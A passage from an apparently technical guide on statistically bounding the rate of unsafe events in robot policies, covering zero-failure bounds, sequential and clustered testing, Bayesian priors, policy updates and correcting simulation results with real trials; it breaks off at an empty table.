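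Subtracting each lower bound from 1 gives an upper bound on the failure rate: 96.5% in the first setting, where the robot failed 92% of the time, and 35.9% in the second, where it failed 24% of the time. A user who needs a 60% success rate could therefore accept the policy in the second setting but not in the first. The experiment counted task failures, not unsafe events.

The exact bound is hard to use for safety claims because it depends on a random number between 0 and 1, which the tester adds to the number of successes. After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.99% if the random number is 0 and 0.76% if it is 0.5. If the number is above 0.95, which happens 1 time in 20, the upper bound is zero. The method is valid on average over many tests, but a company could not credibly tell a regulator that its robot never fails on the basis of a random draw. Ordinary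 Clopper-Pearson is the better choice when the bound has to support a decision to deploy.

### Rates per hour

For robots that work continuously, testers can bound the number of events per hour. If events occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound on λ of 3.0/*T*. This is the Poisson version of the zero-failure bound. The other numerators in the table above also apply, so one event gives a bound of 4.7/*T*.

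Suppose ten robots each work eight hours a day for 50 days, or 4,000 hours in total. The upper bound on the rate is 0.75 events per 1,000 hours if none occur and 1.2 if one occurs. To bound the rate at one dangerous event per million hours, the upper limit for performance level d in ISO 13849-1, the same ten robots would need 3 million hours without an event, which would take about a century.

Adding up hours across robots is valid only if the rate is constant. Ten robots that run for 100 hours each will never reveal a fault that appears after 500 hours without a restart, even though they run for 1,000 hours in total.

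### What 95% confidence means

The 95% describes the procedure, not the particular policy. Whatever the true rate is, the procedure gives a bound below it at most 5% of the time. Suppose a policy's true rate is 1.2% and many teams each test it 300 times. A team gets a bound below 1.2% only if it sees no unsafe event, and the probability of that is 2.7%. Out of 1,000 teams, about 27 would report a bound of 0.99%, which is too low, and the rest would report a bound above 1.2%. If the true rate were 0.5%, no team's bound could be too low, because 0.99% is the lowest bound that 300 trials can give.

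Vincent and colleagues (2024) ran this kind of check on five simulated tasks. For each task, they computed 100 bounds, each from 40 trials. Between 90% and 97% of the bounds held, depending on the task, which is about what chance variation around 95% would produce.

The probability that a policy with a clean record is below its bound depends on how common unsafe policies are, so it may not be 95%. Suppose a company tests 100 policies, of which 90 have a true rate of 1.1% and 10 have a true rate of 0.01%. About 3.3 of the worse policies and 9.7 of the better ones will get through 300 trials without an event, which gives each a bound of 0.99%. Only about 3% of the 100 policies have a true rate above the bound they were given, but they make up a quarter of those with clean records.

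Getting a probability for the policy itself requires a prior, which is a probability for each possible rate before the test. A prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives almost exactly the same figure, 3/*n*. But it also makes a rate between 50% and 51% as likely as one below 1%, which few engineers would believe of a policy they were about to deploy. They may have good reason to be more optimistic than this prior, or less optimistic if their earlier policies turned out to be unsafe. Either way, they need to state and defend their prior.

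The bound is also not an estimate of the rate. If a policy shows no unsafe behaviour in 300 trials, its bound is 0.99%, whether it is unsafe once in 10 million episodes or once in 500. The first policy would almost always produce that result, and the second would produce it more than half the time.

### Planning a test

To plan a test, turn the formula round. If the target rate is *p*, the smallest number of clean trials that can support it is

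*n* = ln(*a*)/ln(1 − *p*)

At 95% confidence, a target of 1% needs 299 trials and a target of 1 in 1,000 needs 2,995.

The plan should also cover the chance that a good policy will pass. The test is designed so that a policy whose rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 2,995 trials without an event. A policy with half that rate meets the target but has only a 22% chance of passing. To have a 95% chance, a policy needs a rate about 58 times lower than the target.

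Testers can make a good policy less likely to fail by running more trials and allowing a few events. They have to set both numbers in advance. For each plan below, if the policy passes, testers can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1 in 1,000.

| Events allowed | Trials needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is half the target | If it is a tenth of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
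| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% | over 99% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% | over 99% |

If the developers believe their policy is ten times safer than the target, allowing one event is probably worth the extra 1,700 trials. If they think it is only twice as safe, no plan in the table gives it a very good chance of passing, and improving the policy may be cheaper than testing it.

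Vincent and colleagues (2023) tested a rule of this kind. It allowed a failure rate of up to 30% and a 20% chance of accepting a worse policy. With ten trials, the rule accepts a policy that fails at most once. They applied it 1,000 times to each of 20 policies for the simulated Ant, and the share of acceptances closely matched the theory. A ten-trial test limits the risk of accepting a bad policy, but it often rejects good ones. By the same formula, a policy that fails in 20% of trials would pass only 38% of the time, but almost always in a test of 500 trials.

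### Stopping when the results look good

All these bounds assume that the testers fixed the number of trials beforehand, but in practice people look at results as they arrive. Suppose a team wants to show that a policy's rate is below 1%. It plans 299 clean trials but sees one event, so it extends the test to 473 trials, which allows one event. After a second event, it extends the test to 628, which allows two. Each plan would have been valid if the team had chosen it at the start.

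The team has instead given itself three chances to pass. If the true rate is 1%, the policy has a 5.0% chance of passing at the first look, a 2.6% chance of failing there but passing at the second, and a 1.8% chance of passing only at the third. The total is 9.3%, nearly double the error the team would report, and more looks would raise it further.

Restarting the count after each event is worse. A policy that is unsafe in 2% of trials will eventually produce 300 clean trials in a row. This takes about 21,000 trials on average, or roughly a day's work for 100 robots. Anyone who sees only the final 300 will calculate a bound of 0.99%, about half the true rate.

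Snyder and colleagues showed the same problem in 2025 work on comparing policies. They simulated a team that reruns Barnard's test, a standard method for comparing two success rates, after each new trial. The rate of false conclusions rose above the 5% limit, but it stayed within the limit with methods designed for repeated testing.

Confidence sequences solve this problem, and Vincent and colleagues recommend them to testers who do not fix the number of trials. A confidence sequence gives a new upper bound after every trial, and there is at least a 95% chance that all of the bounds hold. The tester can therefore stop at any time and for any reason.

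To see how this is possible, imagine a tester who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the rate is 1% or more. Each clean trial multiplies the money by 0.998/0.99, a gain of about 0.8%, and each unsafe event multiplies it by 0.2. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × (0.998/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.2 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the true rate is higher, the tester loses on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting money in a fair or losing game is at most 1 in 20. If the money reaches $20, the tester can therefore reject the claim with 95% confidence, no matter how often they have checked the results.

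| Events so far | Trials needed to show a rate below 1%, plan fixed in advance | Trials needed with this bet, stopping at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 373 |
| 1 | 473 | 574 |
| 2 | 628 | 775 |

Here, being able to check the results at any time requires between a fifth and a quarter more trials. To get the full confidence sequence, the tester repeats the bet for every possible rate and keeps the rates not yet rejected. The upper bound is the highest rate that remains. The tester must choose the multipliers before seeing the trials they apply to.

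### Comparing two policies

Developers often want to know which of two policies is better, and they can find out with fewer trials by using sequential methods. STEP, a sequential method from Snyder and colleagues, lets the evaluator stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, up to a maximum number of trials chosen in advance. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods. On a simulated block-stacking task where one policy never succeeded and the other succeeded 3% of the time, STEP reached a decision after 225 trials of each policy, compared with 329 for the next best method.

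On real robots, the number of trials saved depended on the gap between the policies' success rates. Two versions of a towel-folding policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials, and all the sequential methods detected the difference within 23 trials. When two VLAs put a carrot on a plate in 68% and 76% of 100 trials, none of the methods detected a difference. The researchers estimate that confirming a gap of that size would take at most about 500 trials.

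*Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor method that uses partial credit and continuous scores. The method multiplies a running total after each pair of trials, so the total grows or shrinks like the tester's money above, and testing stops when the total is large enough. On data from more than 4,500 hardware trials and 2,000 simulated ones, it needed up to 70% fewer trials than tests of a fixed size.

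Neither method bounds a rare rate. A comparison can show that policy A is safer than policy B even when both are far too dangerous to deploy. Comparing rare rates also takes many trials. A conventional test needs about 37,000 trials of each policy to have an 80% chance of showing that one with a rate of 1 in 2,000 is safer than one with a rate of 1 in 1,000.

### Choosing the best of ten checkpoints

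During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and often test several before choosing one. If they choose the checkpoint with the best safety record and calculate its bound from the same trials, the bound is too optimistic, because that record may be due to luck.

Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true rate of 1% and each goes through 300 trials. Each has a 4.9% chance of a clean record, so the chance of at least one clean record is 1 − 0.951^10, or about 40%. The developers would choose that checkpoint and report a bound of 0.99%, just below the true rate. Vincent and colleagues (2023) show that, in general, confidence in the chosen bound can fall to 0.95^10, or about 60%.

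Their correction makes each bound stricter. For *m* checkpoints, each bound gets an error probability of 1 − (1 − *a*)^(1/*m*). With ten checkpoints and *a* = 5%, this is 0.51%, and its natural logarithm is −5.3. The zero-failure bound for the winner is therefore about 5.3/*n* instead of 3/*n*. After 300 trials without a failure, that bound is 1.74%. Dividing 5% by ten gives nearly the same result and remains valid even if the checkpoints faced the same test scenes.

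Fresh trials are usually a better solution. Testing ten checkpoints 300 times each takes 3,000 trials and gives a corrected bound of 1.74% at best. The developers could instead spend 500 trials on choosing a checkpoint, 50 for each, and run the remaining 2,500 on the winner. If none of those shows unsafe behaviour, the bound is 0.12%, which needs no correction because those 2,500 trials weren't used to choose the checkpoint. The developers must still report the result if the winner fails, because testing the runner-up next would mean choosing among checkpoints again.

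### What testing alone cannot show

Each tenfold reduction in the target rate requires ten times as many clean trials. The table shows how long ten test robots would take to complete them if each did 200 tasks every day of the year. The last target comes from the earlier example of one serious injury in ten years across a fleet of 1,000 robots.

| Target rate per episode | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Time for ten test robots |
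|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1.5 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4 years |
| 1 in 730 million | 2.2 billion | 3,000 years |

Computer scientists faced this problem with aircraft software decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system with a 1 in 1 billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails once in 10 billion hours on average, so a single test unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 units running together would take an average of 114 years. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than this would take about three times as many hours, all without a failure.

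Their figures assume that the chance of failure is the same for every input, and they treat a changing rate as an even harder case. They also assume that tests run no faster than real use. A system that receives one input a day, each of which takes a tenth of a second to test, would need only 1.32 years of testing. Physical robot trials can't be sped up this way, since a 40-second task takes at least 40 seconds to test.

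Fixing faults during the test doesn't help enough. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes a command and control system that engineers repaired after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Common faults show up first, so those that remain are rarer and removing one makes less difference. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

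A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only apparent way to be confident in a repair is to run the software for a long time without seeing it fail. This is a particular problem for learned policies, because retraining one to stop it dropping pans may change billions of weights and therefore its behaviour around knives. Unless the developers can show that the rest of its behaviour is unchanged, they have to restart the count of failure-free trials from zero.

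Littlewood and Strigini conclude that a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours is reasonable for aircraft. They cite a calculation that this rate gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. An aircraft has many critical systems, so each needs a rate about this low. But they also conclude that nobody knows how to show that complex software meets this requirement.

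Kalra and Paddock applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. Assuming a round figure of one death per 100 million miles for human drivers, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take nearly 14 years to cover that distance. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need about 15 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they are safer at all.

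According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4, its most demanding level, but also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The argument applies to tests that treat the system as a black box and count only its failures. It doesn't rule out other evidence, such as simulation or the measured reliability of an emergency stop. It also doesn't apply to modest targets. With ten robots, a company can show in two days that its policy breaks plates in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes, if the policy is good enough to pass the test.

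A deployed fleet collects evidence much faster than a laboratory, but its customers bear the risk. A thousand robots complete 3 million episodes in 15 days. If none of those episodes is unsafe, they support an upper bound of 1 in 1 million on the rate of unsafe events. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, which a smaller test might well have missed, the fleet will produce about 3,000 unsafe events in those 15 days.

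## Checking whether the trials support the bound

A correctly calculated bound can still be far too low. It is valid only if the trials are independent and come from the operating distribution, and the deployed policy is the one the testers ran. Robot tests often break at least one of these conditions, and the trial record can show no sign of it.

### Repeated trials in the same homes

Suppose testers run 1,000 episodes, 50 in each of 20 homes, and see no unsafe behaviour. If the episodes were independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of unsafe behaviour would be 0.3% per episode. But the episodes in one home share a floor plan, lighting, cupboards and a family's way of giving instructions. A robot that behaves safely in the first ten episodes in a home will probably behave safely in the next forty, so those forty provide less evidence than one episode in each of forty new homes.

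Health surveyors have the same problem when they interview many people in each village. They correct for it with the design effect, for which *Old and new cluster designs in emergency field surveys* gives a simple formula:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

Here *m* is the number of trials per home and ρ is the within-home correlation, which is 0 if the home makes no difference and 1 if every episode in a home turns out the same way. For rare events, ρ is roughly the chance that another episode in a home is unsafe, given that one was.

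With 50 trials per home and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9. The 1,000 trials are therefore as informative as about 169 independent trials (1,000 / 5.9). This is the effective sample size, and it gives a bound of about 1.8%, not 0.3%. Testers can lower the bound by spreading the same 1,000 trials over more homes.

| Homes | Trials in each | Design effect | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% upper bound |
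|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 5.9 | 169 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 10 | 1.9 | 526 | 0.57% |
| 200 | 5 | 1.4 | 714 | 0.42% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.30% |

More trials in the same 20 homes would barely lower the bound. Even 100,000 episodes there without unsafe behaviour would provide only about as much information as 200 independent ones, so the bound would still be 1.5%.

The correction is approximate, because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the chance of seeing no events. If the rate varies smoothly between homes (a beta distribution is a common model) and ρ is 0.1, an exact calculation gives a bound of 0.9%. If a few homes are hazardous and the rest are perfectly safe, it gives about 1.6%. Both are at least three times the 0.3% that the testers would have reported.

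Sometimes the hazard is a property of the home, such as a glass door that the robot's cameras can't detect. If 50 episodes in a home are certain to reveal the hazard, they count as one observation. Clean results from 20 homes then give an upper bound of 13.9% on the share of hazardous homes, or 139 homes among 1,000 customers. If the robot hits the door in only 1 episode in 100, 50 episodes will miss the hazard 61% of the time, and the same results are consistent with 35% of homes being hazardous.

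Dependence also has sources other than homes, and *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, mentions shared setups, shared operators and continuous operation. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial tasks, nobody resets the scene between jobs, so each job starts from whatever state the earlier ones left. Its developers therefore say that an analysis must treat the whole run as the statistical unit or allow for the dependence between jobs. Likewise, in a kitchen that isn't reset between episodes, a robot that leaves a pan handle over the edge of the stove may cause an accident two episodes later. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe how software failures cluster when the inputs drift into a region that the software handles badly and stay there, or when one failure corrupts the software's internal state.

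Testers can avoid much of this by changing the environment after every trial. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder et al.) describes RoboArena's scheme, in which the evaluator picks an environment at random, runs each policy in it once and moves on. Each policy therefore gets only one trial per draw of the environment.

Testers who can't do this need a value for ρ, which is hard to guess. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of clustering on tests of language models. On DROP, which has several questions about each passage, the standard error was 3.05 times as large once he allowed for clustering. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 9. On RACE-H, another reading test with grouped questions, the ratio was only 1.10, so the design effect was about 1.2.

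A company can't estimate ρ from a clean record either, because without any events there is no variation between homes to measure. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) sets out rules for US health surveys, which normally require the effective sample size in the Clopper-Pearson calculation. When a survey finds no events, the effective sample size is undefined, so the rules call for the actual sample size and a statistical review of the result. For a robot company, that fallback would give 0.3%, the most favourable figure available. The company would do better to estimate ρ from near misses, or from an earlier version of the policy that failed often enough to show how failures vary between homes. If it has neither, counting homes instead of episodes is the cautious choice.

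### A test mix that differs from real use

The confidence intervals in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) require testers to draw environments at random from the operating distribution. But testers often use the rooms and people that are easiest to get.

Suppose a child is in the room in 10% of real episodes but only 1% of trials, because families with children are harder to recruit. If the policy behaves unsafely in 1% of episodes with a child present and 0.01% of other episodes, its rate in real use is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0.01% = 0.109%, but its expected rate in the trials is only about 0.02%.

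A test of 3,000 trials in that mix has a 55% chance of showing no unsafe event. The testers would then report an upper bound of 0.10%, which is below the true rate. The bound would therefore be wrong 55% of the time, when it should be wrong at most 5% of the time. If a tenth of the trials had included a child, the bound would have been wrong only about 4% of the time.

Stratified testing corrects this. The testers divide episodes by condition, count the trials in each condition separately, and weight the results by each condition's share of real use. For a test with no unsafe events, the 95% bound on the overall rate is approximately

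3 × the largest value of (share of use ÷ number of trials)

The bound depends on the largest value because, in the worst case that fits a clean record, all the unsafe behaviour occurs in the condition with the fewest trials relative to its use. In the example, 30 trials included a child, so the ratio for that condition is 0.1 ÷ 30, or 1 in 300. This gives a bound of about 1%, ten times what the testers reported. If 300 trials had included a child and 2,700 had not, the ratio would be 1 in 3,000 for both conditions, and the bound would return to 0.1%.

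Weighting also lets testers run extra trials in a dangerous condition without overstating the overall rate. Suppose they run 1,500 trials with a child and 1,500 without, and see 15 unsafe events, all with a child. The raw rate is 0.5%, but the weighted estimate is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 0% = 0.1%. To get an upper bound, they can compute a 97.5% bound for each condition, which is 1.64% with a child and 0.25% without, and apply the same weights to get 0.39%.

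The estimated share of use under each condition also needs evidence. If a child is actually present in 20% of episodes, the bound from the test with 300 and 2,700 trials doubles to 0.2%. Testers who are unsure should use the highest plausible share for the most dangerous condition.

They also need to have recorded the condition in every trial. For self-driving cars, Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, restrict each assessment to a narrow set of operating conditions, such as dry urban streets by day at 10 to 15 metres per second with one software version. A different speed range requires a separate assessment. They also show that failure records without enough detail can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

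### Conditions that nobody tested

If a condition has no trials, its ratio of use to trials is infinite and the rule gives no useful bound. Suppose 0.5% of real episodes take place in a dark room and none of the trials did. The policy might behave unsafely every time it is dark, so the testers have to add 0.5 percentage points to the bound. They can add less only if they have another argument, such as that the robot locks its joints when its cameras see nothing.

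Testers don't know to add a condition that nobody has thought of. Two policies that behave differently only under that condition produce the same results in every trial, so no calculation based on those results can distinguish them.

Random sampling offers some protection against conditions that nobody has listed. If testers draw 3,000 independent episodes at random from real use and a given condition never appears, they can be 95% confident that it makes up less than 0.1% of that use. But they can only sample homes as they are now, and next year's homes may contain a toy or a type of packaging that doesn't exist yet. A bound covers those homes only if they resemble today's, which the trials can't test.

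### What an update does to earlier evidence

A trial is evidence about the weights that ran in it. Suppose version 1 of a policy completes 2,700 clean trials, and version 2, which customers will get, completes 300. Pooling the trials gives a bound of 0.1%, but version 2's own bound is 0.99%. A new camera, gripper or motor controller can also change the robot's behaviour.

Frequent updates therefore limit how low a bound a company can support. Ten test robots that each do 200 tasks a day complete 60,000 episodes in 30 days. If the company releases new weights every 30 days and restarts the count each time, trials on those robots can never support a bound below 1 in 20,000.

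Restarting the count is safe, but it wastes earlier evidence when the change was small. Developers can keep some of that evidence only if they limit how far the new policy can depart from the old one or give reasons to believe the change made nothing worse.

### Limiting how far the policy can change

*SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) proves an upper bound on how often a changed policy will break a safety rule. Developers can calculate this bound before anyone runs or even trains the changed policy. They start with a base policy that testers have already run many times. Those runs give an upper bound, ε_base, on the probability that the base policy breaks the rule in an episode. Both policies choose their actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the situation.

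Suppose that in every situation, the new policy makes no action more than α times as likely as the base policy does. A particular sequence of two actions is then at most α × α times as likely as before, and a sequence of *T* actions at most α^*T* times as likely. This is true of every sequence that leads to a violation, so it is also true of their total probability:

ε_new = ε_base × α^*T*

The developers don't need a model of the environment, but the environment must stay the same. To enforce the limit α, SPoRt replaces the new policy's action probabilities at each step with the closest ones that satisfy it.

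Cloete and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in time without entering a hazardous area. About 10,000 runs of the base policy gave an ε_base of 0.9%, and episodes lasted at most 21 steps.

| Limit on the change per step, α | Multiplier over 21 steps | Bound on violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 0.9% |
| 1.12 | 10.8 | about 10% |
| 1.25 | 108 | about 98% |

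A limit of 25% per step makes the bound practically useless after 21 steps. The robot itself remained much safer than that. Cloete and colleagues ran 1,000 test episodes at each setting, and the upper bound they computed from the violations they saw stayed at around 2.5% over this whole range. (Even with no change, this figure is higher than 0.9%, at least partly because it comes from a tenth as many episodes.) The benefit was also small. At an α of 1.12, the robot took 13.7 steps on average instead of 14.0, so a 2% gain in speed came with an elevenfold increase in the guaranteed limit.

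Longer episodes loosen the bound much more. The researchers had already made the robot choose actions a tenth as often to keep *T* low. For a robot that takes 600 actions in an episode, an α of 1.01 would multiply the bound by about 390. For the bound to at most double, α would have to stay below about 1.0012. The method also requires a base policy that varies its actions. If the base policy always does the same thing in a given situation, every other action has a probability of zero, and no finite α allows the new policy to choose one.

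SPoRt could therefore support small adjustments to a short manoeuvre. Ordinary retraining of a VLA does not limit each action in this way, so the bound does not apply to the retrained policy.

### Combining trials with a stated belief

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) combines clean trials with what assessors already believe about a system. Few assessors could justify the complete prior that ordinary Bayesian inference requires, so CBI requires only part of one. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019), for instance, the assessor mainly has to state a probability θ that the true rate is at or below an engineering goal ε. Many priors fit that statement, and CBI uses the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

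Suppose the claim is that the rate is no higher than *p*, where *p* is above the goal. After a clean test, the least favourable prior puts a probability of θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above *p*. These are the good and bad rates that a clean test does least to separate. After *n* clean miles or episodes, the odds in favour of the claim are approximately

θ/(1 − θ) × e^(*n*(*p* − ε))

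For 95% confidence, the odds must reach 19 to 1. Zhao and colleagues apply this to the claim that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who cause about 1.09 per 100 million miles. The engineering goal is a rate 100 times lower than that. The classical zero-failure calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the car meets the goal starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs only 69 million miles. One who is 10% confident starts at 1 to 9 and needs 476 million, more than the classical method requires. No amount of driving will support a claim that the rate is below the engineering goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

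CBI can also give partial credit for evidence from before a change. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car that has driven safely through a city's winter and now faces its summer. The roads are the same, but adverse scenarios fall from 14% of the total to 9%. Partly because of this, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. 1,000 clean winter scenarios then count for about as much as 120 clean summer ones. If the car already has 200 clean summer scenarios, adding the 1,000 winter ones raises confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 from 84% to 90%. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the assessor still sees a 10% chance that summer is more dangerous. The car's software doesn't change in this example, and the researchers leave software updates to future work.

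One objection to CBI is that its conclusion depends mostly on the prior. The formula above shows how much the prior can matter. In this example, a household robot has a target rate of 1 unsafe event in 10,000 episodes, and the company wants 95% confidence that the actual rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000.

| Confidence beforehand that the robot meets the goal | Clean episodes needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
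| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

A company that declares itself 95% confident before testing needs no trials. Lowering that starting confidence from 90% to 50% quadruples the number of trials required, and it may be hard to say what evidence would justify one figure over the other.

Zhao and colleagues defend relying on the belief by saying that it has to come from evidence. They suggest simulation, experience with similar projects, or a simple safety subsystem outside the learned software that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The classical method doesn't use such evidence, however good it is. With CBI, the belief is also a single number that a regulator can challenge, and a convenient choice of prior can't add further optimism.

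That is a fair defence of the method, but the company must still justify its number and its assumption that the trials are independent. Salako and Zhao show that if assessors doubt that assumption and their initial confidence in the system is too low, a long clean test can eventually make them less confident. This is because, after enough trials, a clean record is more likely to come from a dangerous system whose failures occur in rare, long bursts than from a good system whose failures are scattered.

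An assessor might justify a prior of 90% for a robot with an independent, well-tested emergency stop, if the stop prevents the unsafe event. Even then, new weights can change which mistakes the stop has to handle. If a VLA's only safeguard is its own training, little evidence supports a prior that high, and the assessor would do better to use 50% or less and run the extra trials.

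## Combining simulation with real trials

A company that needs 300,000 clean trials may want to run them in a simulator, where many episodes can run at once, nobody has to reset the scene, and nobody can get hurt. If a policy completes 1 million independent simulated episodes without an unsafe event, the zero-failure bound on its rate of unsafe events in the simulator is 3 in 1 million. This bound applies to the real world only if the simulator is exact. Vincent and colleagues (2023) assume this when they derive bounds from simulated episodes, but they acknowledge that it never quite holds in practice.

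### Errors that hide unsafe events

Simulator errors can make a policy look more dangerous than it is, which wastes engineers' time, or safer than it is, which hides unsafe events. Physics errors can do either. If a simulated gripper holds a greasy pan handle as firmly as a dry one, drops caused by grease won't appear in simulation, but if the simulated handle is too slippery, the robot will drop the pan too often.

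Errors in a simulator's visual appearance change what the policy sees. If a glass door shows up more clearly in the simulated camera image than in a real one, the policy may avoid the door in simulation but hit it in a real hallway. Developers can introduce such errors while trying to improve a simulator. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, researchers at Princeton University and elsewhere adjusted the simulated lighting until the policy performed as well as possible. Their method uses real trials to correct the resulting bias. Without those trials, the same adjustment could hide failures caused by poor lighting.

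Errors in how a simulator models human behaviour are probably the most dangerous. A real robot may burn a child because the child grabs at the pan, but a simulated child does that only if the simulator's designers allowed for it. A simulator with no people in it always gives an injury rate of zero.

Errors in the mix of scenarios are the easiest to correct because testers can reweight simulated results as they do real ones. Reweighting cannot correct for conditions that the simulator never produces.

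### Allowing for a known limit on the mismatch

Vincent and colleagues give a correction for testers who know a limit on the simulator's error. Suppose the real rate of unsafe events is at most α above the simulated rate. (For outcomes with a range of costs, they use the one-sided Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which compares the chances that the cost stays below each possible level. For pass/fail outcomes, it reduces to this difference in rates.)

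A bound that ignores the mismatch between simulation and reality has less confidence than its stated level. Suppose the rate of unsafe events is 0.5% per episode in simulation and 1% in reality. Testers who see no unsafe event in 300 simulated episodes will report a 95% upper bound of 0.99%, which is below the real rate. This happens with probability 0.995^300, or 22%, so the bound's actual confidence is 78%, not 95%. More simulation makes this worse, because the bound converges to the simulated rate. With 3,000 simulated episodes, the bound is at or above 1% only about 8% of the time.

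Testers add α to the bound to restore the confidence. With an α of 0.5 percentage points, the bound of 0.99% becomes 1.49%. Vincent and colleagues checked this correction on the simulated Ant robot by changing how much its starting state varied, with α set to 5, 10 and 15 percentage points. The corrected bound kept its intended confidence whenever the actual mismatch was no larger than α.

The limit may also be stated as a total-variation distance, the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any event. If this distance is 0.01, the real rate of unsafe events can be up to 1 percentage point above the simulated rate, so α is 0.01.

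| Clean simulated episodes | 95% upper bound in the simulator | 95% upper bound in the real world |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 1.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.03% |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 1.0003% |
| 1 billion | 0.0000003% | 1.0000003% |

No amount of simulation can show that the rate of unsafe episodes is below 1% if simulated and real outcomes may differ in 1% of episodes. All of those episodes could be unsafe in the real world even if every simulated episode was safe. For the fleet of 1,000 robots, a 1% rate would mean 2,000 unsafe events a day.

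To support a target of 1 in 100,000, α, the allowed gap between simulation and reality, would have to be smaller than 1 in 100,000. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that choosing α may be difficult. It could be measured with real trials, but if the simulated rate is close to zero, showing that the real rate exceeds it by less than 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 real trials with no unsafe behaviour. Those trials would support the target without a simulator.

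*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) works through an example of checking a self-driving car simulator against 500 real tests, 17 of which were failures, with a tolerance of 2 percentage points. That tolerance may be useful when the failure rate is 3.4%, but it is 2,000 times a target failure rate of 1 in 100,000. The paper also cautions that comparing average failure rates stops working when failures are rare.

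### Prediction-powered inference

Testers who don't know α can estimate the simulator's average error from real trials and correct for it. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method for this in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It combines a few expensive, accurate measurements with many cheap, unreliable ones. For a robot policy, the steps are:

1. Draw situations at random from the operating distribution and build a simulated copy of each.
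2. Choose some of them at random, and run each of these both on the real robot and in the simulator.
3. In each pair, subtract the simulated result from the real one. The average difference estimates the simulator's error.
4. Run the remaining situations in the simulator only, and average the results.
5. Add the average difference to the simulated average, and compute an interval that allows for chance variation in both.

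Suppose testers run 100 pairs. Both runs are unsafe in 6 pairs, only the real run is unsafe in another 6, and only the simulated run is unsafe in 2. The real rate is 12% and the simulated rate is 8%, a difference of 4 percentage points. The rate in 10,000 further simulated episodes is 9%, and adding the 4-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 13%.

The width of the interval depends mainly on how much the differences vary between pairs. Here their standard deviation is 0.28, which gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points over 100 pairs. The simulated sample is large, so it adds very little to this error. The approximate 95% interval is 13% ± 5.5 points, whereas the 100 real trials alone would give 12% ± 6.4 points. Without simulation, testers would need about 133 real trials for an equally narrow interval, so using the simulator reduces the number of real trials by a quarter.

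They can't skip the correction. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, intervals that took the predictions at face value missed the true value.

### SureSim on a real robot arm

The Princeton researchers' method, SureSim, applies prediction-powered inference to robot policies. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single image. A real arm tried to pick up each object and put it on a plate or in a box, and they scored each attempt from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (task complete). A single simulated run predicts a single real run poorly, so for each real starting position they averaged 20 simulated runs, with the object at different points in a 2 cm square.

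| Policy and test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
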